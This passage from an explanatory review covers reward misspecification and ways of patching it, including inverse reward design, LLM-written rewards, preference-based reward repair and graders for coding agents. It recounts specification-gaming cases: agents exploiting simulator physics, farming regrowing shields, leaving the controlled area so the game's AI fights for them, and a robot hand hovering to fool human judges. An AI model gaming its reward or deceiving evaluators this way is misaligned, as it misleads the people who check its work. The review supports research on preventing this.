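where V is the value, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test environments, and β is larger for a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward, given the one the designer wrote.

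Suppose the candidates for the true reward give lava a weight of −10, 0 or +10 and agree on everything else. If the test environments contain no lava, all three assign the same value to the robot's behaviour there, so the written reward is no evidence for one over another. The robot therefore remains uncertain about the value of lava. If it plans cautiously, giving weight to the bad possibilities, it goes around the lava. It remains confident that dirt is better than grass, because the test environments contained both.

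Hadfield-Menell and colleagues evaluated the method in gridworlds with a simulated designer. The results of Booth and colleagues support its premise, since many experts wrote rewards that were right for some layouts and wrong for others. The method helps less with exploits that are already possible in the test environments. If the designer of the boat race tested the boat on a course with the lagoon and missed the circling, the method would treat circling as approved behaviour.

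*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applied the same idea to a common tuning problem, where fixing the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and these rewards need not agree. A computer then multiplies the probabilities from all the environments, which favours true rewards that could explain all the designer's choices. For example, a kitchen with a vase and no people provides evidence about the weight on vases, and a room with a person in it provides evidence about the weight on people. The robot plans in new environments with the average of the resulting distribution.

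They tested this on people recruited online. Thirty participants used sliders to set the reward for a gridworld, and 60 set the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a vase, a table and a person's head and torso. Each participant tuned rewards both one environment at a time and for all environments together. Averaged over the two studies, tuning one environment at a time took 51.4% less time and gave 69.8% less regret (the shortfall from the best attainable true reward) in new environments.

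Part of the benefit could have come from the inference rather than the separate tuning, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the jointly tuned reward. This reduced its regret in the gridworld, but separate tuning still did significantly better both there and with the arm.

Further experiments found that the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two features, the trade-offs were easy with either method, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. Participants spent longer on environments where few rewards produced the right behaviour, but those environments led to lower regret because finding a reward that works there rules out more alternatives. A designer who wants a reward to generalise should therefore include some environments like these.

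In all these experiments, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take and asked for a reward that produced it. The experiments therefore tested only how people turn a known goal into a numerical reward. A designer who patches an exploit often has a different problem, because the original goal was incomplete.

### Checking a reward against ranked examples

Another remedy avoids training altogether during tuning. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank a set of recorded behaviours, rank the same behaviours by their total reward, and measure the agreement. They call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a trajectory being the record of one run. It is a form of Kendall's correlation:

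(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

In their example, a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Under this reward, the gamble ranks above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The four options make six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches most people's on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. The designer can see that something is wrong with the reward without training a car on it.

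Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, with and without the coefficient. The coefficient was based on rankings of 12 recorded runs, which came from the true objective as a stand-in for an expert. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings.

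Choosing between two rewards is much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences, along with the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on the final weights. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, compared with 20% when the practitioner had not.

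The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. In the group of five without the coefficient, the average success rate was 20% with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one participant's reward succeeded nearly every time and the other four almost never did. Participants in that group had adjusted their weights 50 times on average. Those with the coefficient made nearly as many adjustments, 44, so the improvement came from the direction of the changes.

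Because the coefficient requires no training, a designer who tunes with it cannot overfit to a learning algorithm, but can still overfit to the chosen examples. Muslimani and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that if the ranked runs come from one part of the task, the coefficient may miss faults elsewhere, and they recommend runs with visibly different behaviour. A reward can score a perfect 1 and still have an exploit that appears in none of the examples. In the boat race, for instance, ranking a hundred clips of boats on the course would not reveal the exploit in the lagoon.

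Since people still needed dozens of adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues then used a computer to fit the eight weights to all 148 of the expert's comparisons. Agents trained on the fitted rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards from participants who had the coefficient. Agents trained on Lunar Lander's built-in reward, which uses the same features, landed there 100% of the time. Better weights therefore existed, but neither the participants nor the computer reliably found them from the expert's preferences.

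### Handing the loop to a language model

Eureka, the 2023 system from Ma and colleagues, automated the whole loop. It gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment. In each of five rounds, the model wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained a policy on each and scored it with a fixed measure of success. The system then returned the best candidate to the model with a summary of how the value of each part of the reward had changed during training. It repeated the five-round search five times.

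The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Ma and colleagues retrained policies on every final reward five times, which guards against crediting a reward for one lucky training run. They also used training settings that other researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

Booth and colleagues found that the same reward can work with one algorithm and fail with another. Eureka addresses this by giving the language model a summary of how the algorithm in use responds to each part of the reward. The process is designed to fit the reward to that algorithm, which makes sense if the aim is one well-trained policy, but the finished reward may not suit a different algorithm.

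Many variations followed, but researchers tested them on different tasks with different language models, so the results were hard to compare. In October 2026 a team from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh published a common benchmark, BIRD, in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The team compared six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds, and the sixth trained four.

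A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. It keeps a population of candidate reward functions and can combine them, whereas Eureka revises only the current best one. No other method consistently beat the rest.

The team then took 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of its own, and switched them on one at a time in simpler versions of the loop. Only four clearly helped:

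- judging each candidate by the point in training at which its policy earned the most of the candidate's own reward
- giving the model a summary of the results
- scoring candidates by whether the policy completed the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of the search

None of these is an elaborate search strategy, and many of the team's ideas made no clear difference. Combining a few simple choices worked better. The team tried 24 combinations on four robot-arm tasks, and two versions of the winning combination ranked first and second overall. Both versions kept their places when the team excluded every task used in development. Tuning the procedure on a few tasks therefore carried over to others, although all were simulated robot tasks.

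Scores improved less with each round. The team says this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure. Such a search can refine what the first draft measures but seldom adds anything that draft left out.

A separate test measured whether revision improves results. The team had Eureka generate 16 candidates in total and varied how they were split into rounds, from a single round of 16 with no feedback to 16 rounds of one. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks the split made little difference, so 16 independent first drafts did about as well as a chain of revisions. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object), the single round did worst. Feedback helped mainly on tasks that the first drafts had not already solved.

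### The score and the intent

The levelling off means these searches settle, at least over five rounds. The BIRD team compared each round's best reward with the reference reward, which comes with the environment and is hidden from the language model. Their measure of distance ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the robot-arm tasks, first drafts were fairly close to the reference reward, at 0.2 to 0.3, and further rounds did not bring them closer. Of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

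This isn't a failure in itself, because the reference reward is only another proxy, and rewards that differed from it trained policies that scored just as well. But it shows that successive revisions don't converge on one correct reward, because the search improves the policy's score and many different rewards can do that.

The result then depends on the score used to choose between revisions. In HumanoidBench, the reference reward itself favoured unnatural walking and crawling. Across all tasks, the team's two raters agreed less about naturalness than about whether a policy had completed its task. On HumanoidBench, however, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one. In Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm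 at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. More rounds of revision would not correct either fault, because the score does not reflect it.

The problem is much smaller when the score matches human judgment, as it did on the robot-arm tasks. Human ratings of completion there had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score, compared with 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. When the task is to press a button or close a drawer, there are few ways to score well without doing what was intended. There are many more when the task is to walk, because the task description states the goal but not how the robot should move.

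One of the six methods replaces the score with a judge, a model that rates policies from images of each run. In the BIRD team's tests, the judge's ratings of the best policies differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. The judge was therefore least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, the distinction that matters most late in a search.

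People could also do the judging. REvolve originally ranked candidates by asking people to choose between videos, but the benchmark used its automated version, so the comparison doesn't show how much human judgement in every round would help. Anyone watching would probably have rejected the flailing humanoids. The itch-scratching robot is harder to judge, because the raters often couldn't see from the video whether the tool was touching the patient, let alone how hard it was pressing.

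## Patch histories from game simulators

Researchers have often patched simulated games by hand. Four such histories date from 2017 to 2024, and most of their detail comes from accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected or quoted. Each system learned a single task and is far weaker than current AI, but the histories are useful because they sometimes include what happened after the patch.

If the same flaw keeps producing new exploits after each patch, the patches are overfitting to the last exploit. Patching makes progress when each exploit comes from a separate flaw, and it could converge if the flaws eventually run out.

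### Hide-and-seek without a fence

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with blocks, ramps and movable walls. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and the hiders had a head start. In early versions the playground had no boundary, and the hiders always won by picking up a wall, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and running backwards without stopping.

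The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty based on how far an agent went outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the new walls. The enclosure was a cause patch, because running away only worked in an endless space. The penalty alone would have been a symptom patch, since it discouraged running away but left the space open.

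The teams then began to play as the researchers had hoped. Hiders locked blocks into doorways to keep the seekers out, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. But both teams also found faults in MuJoCo, the simulation's physics engine. Seekers moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner of the playground at the right angle went through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

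Box surfing was independent of the first exploit, because the fault that allowed it had nothing to do with the size of the playground. That fault was presumably there from the start, but seekers had little use for it while the hiders were running away, because there was no shelter to reach.

The ramp exploit relied on a separate fault, but the patch helped make it possible, since an endless playground has no corner to push a ramp into. The distance penalty didn't prevent the exploit because it applied to agents, and the hiders stayed inside. So a cause patch can permanently end one exploit and still add something new to exploit.

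Hide-and-seek may have exposed so many faults because the two teams were competing. Whenever one team found a winning strategy, the other had a reason to look for a way around it. Most patched rewards aren't searched for faults this persistently.

### StarCraft agents that kept their enemies alive

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) define the goal as winning as many battles as possible, and they count running out of time as a loss. They provide a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the default is a shaped reward, which also gives credit for progress during the battle, such as damaging or killing enemies.

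Some enemy units have shields that regrow if nobody hits them for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare these units, let the shields recover and then shoot the shields down again. The boat race had the same flaw, because targets reappeared after each hit.

The incentive is easy to calculate for a battle between three of the agents' units, called Stalkers, and five enemy Zealots. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduces a lightweight version of the benchmark, gives the formula for the original. Agents earn one point for each point of health or shield they remove, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. The total is then scaled so that a straightforward win earns 20. A Zealot has 100 health and 50 shield points, so five of them give:

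| What the agents do | Points | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all health and shields once | 750 | 15 |
| Kill all five Zealots | 50 | 1 |
| Win the battle | 200 | 4 |
| Remove all five shields again after they regrow | 250 | 5 |

Removing the shields a second time earns as much as the kills and the victory combined, and agents can repeat it until time runs out. A perfect agent would do this until the last moment and then win, but that requires killing five enemies just in time. An agent that never kills anyone can still earn a reward of more than 20.

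*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues, 2021) reports this exploit with a new learning algorithm. The algorithm won at least 78% of the time on the other 13 battles tested, but its median win rate over ten runs of this one was 0%. The agents had learned that keeping the enemies alive earned more reward than killing them.

Three other algorithms in the comparison won this battle 98% to 100% of the time. Differences in training settings may explain part of the gap, but an exploit that ruins one algorithm's results can evidently go unnoticed with another. It can also look like ordinary difficulty. When Samvelyan and colleagues tested the QMIX algorithm on the same battle in 2019, its median win rate was 31%. They noticed that the agents sometimes led the Zealots on a chase more skilfully than in an easier battle, yet won less often.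 They suggested that longer episodes made learning harder, but agents that were farming shields might show the same pattern.

Dharna and colleagues write that the shield exploit was patched, but they don't describe the patch. It did not protect everyone who used the benchmark, since Zawalski and colleagues encountered the exploit two years after the benchmark's release. In 2023, *SMAClite* still warned that regrowing shields could push the total reward above 20. The patch may have been incomplete or never part of the default reward, so we can't tell whether it addressed the symptom or the cause.

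A simple cause patch would deduct a point from agents for every shield point that enemies regrew, so removing the shields again would only win back what the agents had lost. Apart from discounting, this is the kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe, where the potential is the negative of the enemies' remaining health and shields.

### Letting the game fight for them

SMAC agents also found a way to avoid fighting. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the reward was rising in early experiments and training seemed to be going well. When the team looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area where the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and was good enough to win.

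The reward was accurate here, because the team did win. The fault was in the environment, which let the built-in AI take over when agents crossed the boundary. The designers patched the cause by changing what happened at the boundary, rather than patching the symptom by penalizing agents for crossing it.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe a related precaution. In the normal game, an idle unit fights back automatically when attacked. They disabled this for the agents' units so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. They don't present this as a response to an exploit, but it removed another way the game could have fought for the agents.

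It is unclear which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues say that agents left the controlled area after the designers had patched the shield exploit. But Foerster places the escape in "the first experiments", which used no reward shaping. Farming shields helps agents only with a shaped reward, because with the sparse reward, agents that farm shields until time runs out lose. Foerster's account therefore suggests that the escape came first, or that the two exploits arose in separate experiments. The main text of the 2019 paper mentions neither exploit and presents both rewards as options in the finished benchmark, so it doesn't settle the order.

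The two exploits are independent, whatever their order. One depends on a reward that agents can collect repeatedly for the same damage, and the other on a simulator fault that gives them control. Fixing either fault would leave the other in place. The evidence doesn't support the claim that agents responded to the shield patch by breaking the simulator.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, an adventure game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before achieving anything important. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. The program compared each screen with a collection of shrunken copies of earlier ones. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program added a copy of the new screen to the collection.

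This quickly got the agent out of the room where the game begins. It then stopped at a spot in the first town with moving water, flowers and people. Their movement kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn reward by standing there. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent that seeks novelty can get stuck in front of a TV showing random static.

Whidden increased how different a screen had to be to count as new. The animations stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues mention no later exploit of the novelty reward.

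One change to the threshold could be enough if entering a new area always alters the screen more than the animations do. Suppose, for illustration, that the animations alter it by at most 4 units and entering a new area alters it by at least 10. A threshold of 3 would reward the agent for watching flowers, but any threshold between 4 and 10 would reward only exploration. If a later town had an animation that altered the screen by 12 units, no threshold could exclude it and still reward every new area.

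The patch therefore fixed more than the symptom but not the underlying cause. It removed the reward for small animations in general, not just for flowers, but a different picture still counted as a sign of progress. Dharna and colleagues suggest a deeper change, in which the agent would receive a description of what is on the screen instead of the pixels. The description of a flower would then stay the same as the flower moved. They add that this might only shift the problem, since the agent could look for endless novelty in the descriptions.

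### A robot hand in front of the camera

In the oldest of the four histories, from 2017, researchers used human judgments instead of a written reward. In this early form of RLHF, a person compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it, and the judges approved.

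Krakovna and colleagues classify this as a flaw in the human feedback rather than a learned reward that generalises badly from good feedback. More comparisons can correct bad generalisation, but they would not have helped here, because the judges would have kept approving the trick.

The researchers instead added visual cues to the scene so that people could judge depth. Hovering had earned reward because the judges couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object, so this was a cause patch. In their blog post, they claimed only to have "addressed this particular problem". The judges still saw the scene from one side, so a failure hidden behind the hand could presumably have fooled them. No later exploit appears in the published accounts.

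### How far to trust the stories

In these histories, patches that fixed the cause of an exploit generally ended it, and later exploits came from other faults. The way these stories were collected makes them unsuitable for estimating a success rate.

Dharna and colleagues asked researchers for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached people who had already told them a good story. They collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new. Krakovna and colleagues similarly compiled their list of about 60 examples from existing lists and contributions. Neither group counted the rewards that someone patched once and then used without trouble, and Whidden's simple fix was recorded only because the failure before it was funny.

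The effect can be large. Suppose researchers make 1,000 patches and a striking new exploit follows 50 of them, or 5%. If people report one in five of those failures but only one in 500 of the 950 successes, someone collecting the reports will receive ten failures and about two successes, so patching will seem to fail more than 80% of the time.

Some failures are missing too, because nobody noticed them. The reward curve did not show that StarCraft's built-in AI was doing the fighting, and the team found out only by looking at the behaviour. Other exploits are found only with a better search algorithm. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent whose task in the dungeon game NetHack was to reach a character called the Oracle. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, which the environment accepted as success. Earlier algorithms tested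 in the same environment had not found this trick, so a collector would have had no reason to doubt that reward before then.

The accounts are usually reliable about whether an exploit happened, since the people involved saw it and can explain how it worked. Zawalski and colleagues also independently confirmed the shield exploit. The accounts are less reliable about the order of events and the details of a patch, particularly when researchers recall them years later, as the two StarCraft exploits show.

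Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining models in response to each new exploit cannot reliably prevent others. The stories support that conclusion, because a few counterexamples are enough to show that a method is unreliable. But the stories can't show how often patching fails, or whether it reduces the number of exploits that remain.

Isolating a patch's effect on exploits would require running the same search for exploits, with the same algorithm and amount of training, before and after the patch. Nobody did this in any of the four cases. In hide-and-seek, for example, the seekers first trained against hiders who ran away, but after the patch they trained against hiders who built shelters. The agents found box surfing only in the enclosed playground, where they were also learning to solve a different problem.

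## Repairing a reward from human preferences

Automating the patches lets an experiment repeat the same search for exploits after each one. In October 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced an automated system, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction from a person's choices between pairs of runs. They tested it on tasks whose true reward they knew but hid from the system, so they could measure after each patch whether the policy's true reward had risen.

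### The repair loop

The designer supplies a proxy reward and a reference policy, which is any available way of doing the task, such as an imitation of past practice. The repaired reward is

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. A neural network computes the correction g, which starts at zero. A perfect correction always exists, because g could equal the true reward minus the proxy. PBRR relies on this difference being easier to learn than a whole reward, which is plausible if the designer got most of the reward right.

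In each round, the system trains a policy on the current r_new and records some runs of both that policy and the reference policy. A person compares each run of the trained policy with each run of the reference policy. The system then refits g from scratch to all the preferences collected so far. Keeping the old preferences makes it harder for a later correction to reopen an earlier loophole.

The system fits g by minimising a loss with three parts:

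L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref, the standard loss in RLHF, assumes that a person prefers one run to another with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first run's total reward minus the second's. The loss is high when the repaired reward makes the person's actual choices improbable, so it keeps the system from ignoring the preferences.

L⁺ covers the pairs that the designer's original reward already ranks correctly. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over those pairs, where g(τ) is the total correction to run τ. L⁺ discourages changes to rewards that seem to be working.

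L⁻ covers the pairs that the original reward ranks wrongly and averages g² for the preferred run only. The system can fix a wrong ranking by raising the reward of the better run or lowering that of the worse one. L⁻ penalizes raising the better run's reward, which stops the system from inflating the reward for whatever the reference policy does. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as preferences accumulate, so the data can eventually override both assumptions.

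### Correcting one transition

Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of four routes and the episode then ends. The designer's reward overrates the route across a garden, and the reference policy always takes the main road. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Proxy reward | True value | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Main road (reference) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
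| Alley | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Bridge | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The first policy takes the garden route. The person compares it with the main road and prefers the main road. With L_pref alone, the system could raise the main road's reward by 9, to 11. The next policy would take the main road, as the reference does, so comparing the two would provide no new information and the robot would keep taking a route worth 4.

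L⁻ penalises that change, so the system lowers the garden's reward by 9 instead. The alley, which is the best route, now has the highest reward. In the next round the person prefers the alley to the main road. The original reward also ranks the alley higher, so L⁺ favours leaving both rewards unchanged.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that one comparison is enough in problems with this structure, however many options there are. Choosing pairs at random would take an average of n/2 comparisons for n options, or 500 for 1,000 routes.

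But suppose the bridge is really worth 12. Every step above stays the same, because the bridge's proxy reward is only 1 and no policy tries it. The alley still beats the main road, so the reward stops changing while the robot earns 9 instead of 12. The paper gives a similar example, in which PBRR settles on a policy that isn't the best because the proxy underrates a good option and nothing leads the system to try it.

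### What the theorems guarantee

For a version of PBRR with extra exploration, total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Regret in each round is the gap between the best possible performance and the average performance of the two policies compared. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on total regret rises about tenfold, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

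The proof assumes that a run's total reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow the probability formula above. It also assumes either that the system knows how the environment responds to actions or that there are finitely many states and actions. This version keeps a set of policies that could still be the best. If the reference policy is no longer in the set, or comparing it with the trained policy would reveal too little, the system compares the two policies in the set whose difference is most uncertain.

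Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left this exploration out of their main experiments because it is intractable with complex rewards. The bound cannot cover this simpler version. If the reference falls short of the best policy by 5 and the system uses it in every round, each round adds at least 2.5 to the regret, so total regret grows in proportion to T.

They tested the exploring version in three random environments with six states each. Regret grew more slowly than √T over the second half of 50,000 rounds. To get this result, they had to use a narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem's, because with too wide a margin the system could not rule out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

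Theorem 4.3 covers a version that always uses the reference policy, as the main experiments do. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true performance is at least as good as the reference policy's. This holds because the person has already compared the unchanged policy with the reference, and the repaired reward agrees with those comparisons. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so none of its runs can rank below any of the reference's runs under that reward, and the person must have ranked them the same way.

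This argument assumes error-free preferences over every run that either policy could produce, and a reward that fits them all. It also assumes that people judge runs by how much worse each action was than the best one available. In the experiments, the simulated judge compared total rewards, made random errors and saw only a sample of runs.

Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak. In the delivery example, it ensures only a value of 4, whether the best route is worth 9 or 12. It also doesn't ensure that the policy will ever stop changing. The paper shows that the repaired reward is unhackable in the strict sense of Skalse and colleagues, but only relative to a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference, so a third policy could still exploit the reward.

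### Four tasks with a known true reward

The main experiments used four simulated tasks in which earlier researchers had already observed reward hacking.

| Task | What training on the proxy produced | Reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic lockdown rules | Strict lockdowns even when infections were low, because the proxy omitted their political cost | Imitates governments' actual strategies | 6,241 |
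| Dosing insulin | Cheap treatment at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Controlling self-driving cars at a motorway junction | Cars that blocked the slip road, which kept the average speed high | Imitates a few runs of simulated human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | A robot that stood at a sprinkler, which made the tomatoes look watered | Waters three of the nine tomatoes | 361 |

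Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives. One trained on the unrepaired proxy but penalised the policy for straying from the reference. Two learned a reward from scratch from preferences, one of them with the same penalty. The other two learned a correction to the proxy by a different method, again one with the penalty and one without. The researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty's form and strength, an advantage that PBRR didn't have.

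After two corrections, PBRR did better than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. Its final policies beat the reference on all four tasks, and no alternative finished ahead of PBRR. These results came from three independent runs per method, so the team later added six more, though for fewer rounds on every task except tomatoes. Across all nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic. That test is lenient because each round gives PBRR another chance to pass. More convincingly, from the second round onwards, PBRR's average score, leaving out the best and worst runs, was never below any alternative's.

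PBRR was also steadier than the other methods on the pandemic, traffic and tomato tasks. The other methods' performance often rose after one batch of preferences and fell after the next. A designer without access to the true reward couldn't tell whether the latest batch had raised or lowered performance. In the tomato task, the method that learned from scratch was trained on many pairs in which the better run visited more tomatoes. After about 1,800 preferences, it had learned to reward every step onto a tomato square, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each. The next policy stayed on one tomato. The boat race reward had the same flaw, but here the learning method introduced it.

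Both the comparisons with the reference and the three-part loss contributed to PBRR's success. With the standard loss, PBRR did worse and was less stable on every task. In the tomato task, this version inflated the reward for squares that the reference visited and neglected the other squares, as in the delivery example. The reference didn't need to be good, since replacing it with an untrained, random policy barely changed the results. But Theorem 4.3 then guarantees only that PBRR does no worse than random, so the theorem explains little of PBRR's success.

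The starting reward matters more. PBRR could repair rewards that undervalued good behaviour, though it needed more preferences to do so in the tomato task. When it started from a random neural network instead of a designer's reward, it didn't reach near-optimal performance on that task. PBRR can correct a reward that is wrong in places, but it still needs the designer to supply useful information about the goal.

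### Simulated judges

A computer program supplied all the preferences by calculating each run's true reward and adding random errors. This simulated judge is sometimes wrong about close pairs, but it can't be fooled by appearances, as people were when the robot hand hovered in front of the object. Doubling the noise, which would lower the judge's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%, for example, reduced PBRR's performance on the tomato task. The experiments didn't test mistakes that the judge makes every time.

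Giving this many preferences would also be a burden for people. At ten seconds per comparison, one round of the pandemic task would take about 17 hours. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, a real expert labelled 148 pairs. ITERS, an earlier repair method, asks people to explain their feedback on whole runs, so each judgement carries more information. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) reports that ITERS corrected rewards in three tasks with a handful of marked runs, though the feedback was also simulated.

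Every round also requires training a policy, which can be expensive or unsafe outside a simulator. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) removes this step. A language model proposes measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. The system then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, collects judgments of which is better and learns the features' weights from those judgments. On versions of the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, the resulting rewards agreed with the true reward more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly. But this comparison used 500 runs from policies trained on the true reward, and such runs are unlikely to include an exploit of the learned reward.

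### When the proxy leads nowhere useful

The two alternatives that correct the proxy are based on *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025). This method also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but it uses only the standard preference loss and has no reference policy. It collects preferences on pairs generated by the policy being trained.

This worked well for robot arms. On a button-pressing task where 10% of the preference labels were wrong, the method succeeded 99% of the time when it started from a simple hand-written reward. A comparable method without a starting reward succeeded 16% of the time. With 15% of labels wrong, the figures fell to 46% and 2%. Cao and colleagues also tested the method with real people. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot learned faster with the corrected reward than with one learned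 from scratch.

The same approach did badly on the tomato task. The first policy went straight to the sprinkler, and its runs differed only in how many tomatoes it happened to pass on the way. The judge preferred runs that passed more of them, so the system raised the reward for that part of the grid. Later policies kept returning there and never explored the other tomatoes. The preferences were accurate, but they all concerned one small region. PBRR avoided this because the judge also saw the reference policy's runs, which were different.

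Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method works for robot arms because the starting rewards there already lead towards the goal. But when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a starting reward, so that it favoured moving away from the goal, the robot still reached 100% success, which doesn't fit this explanation well. They say their correction takes the original reward's value as an input and can learn to reverse it. The timing of preference collection may also matter. Cao and colleagues collected preferences every 5,000 training steps, while the policy was still trying different behaviour, whereas the tomato experiment trained a policy fully before each batch of preferences.

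### Training longer on the repaired reward

A reward can guide one policy well during repair and still fail when used to train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated this on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. They learned rewards from simulated preferences while a policy trained, then froze each reward and trained new policies on it from scratch. When the original policy trained longer between batches of preferences, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse. They suggest that the preferences came to cover mostly good running, so the reward overfitted to it and guided untrained policies poorly.

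Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a similar test on the repaired rewards for the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. They froze each reward and used it to train new policies with different random seeds. After as much training as in the repair loop, these policies were close to the best attainable on all three. The repaired rewards had therefore not overfitted to one policy.

The researchers then kept training well beyond that point. Performance held up on the traffic task and improved on the pandemic task, but it eventually deteriorated on insulin dosing, even though the reward hadn't changed. Knox and colleagues had warned of this overfitting to short training runs, which the PBRR experiments used to make repeated rounds practical.

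The paper recommends training new policies for about as long as the policies used in the repair. This may be good enough for someone who wants one working policy and can check its true performance. But the reward is still faulty, and a more efficient learning algorithm might reach the same bad behaviour within the recommended number of steps.

The natural next step for insulin would have been to compare the longer-trained policies with the reference and refit the correction. The published test didn't include this step, so it doesn't show whether one more round of correction would have been enough or whether the reward would have failed again each time training was extended.

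## Patching the test systems that score coding and computer-use agents

Researchers who study software agents have gone a step further than the insulin experiment by patching a test system, attacking the patched version afresh and sometimes patching it again. An agent is a language model that works on a computer by itself, editing files, running commands or clicking through web pages. A program called a grader then checks the result. For a bug fix, the grader typically runs a set of tests and reports a pass if they all succeed.

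Developers use collections of such tasks, called benchmarks, to compare models. They also train models on similar tasks, often with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the grader is then the reward function. What earns reward depends on the tests, but also on which files the agent can change before they run, where the grader stores its results, and whether the agent can find the answer on the disk or online. The specification therefore includes the grader's code and how well the grader is separated from the agent.

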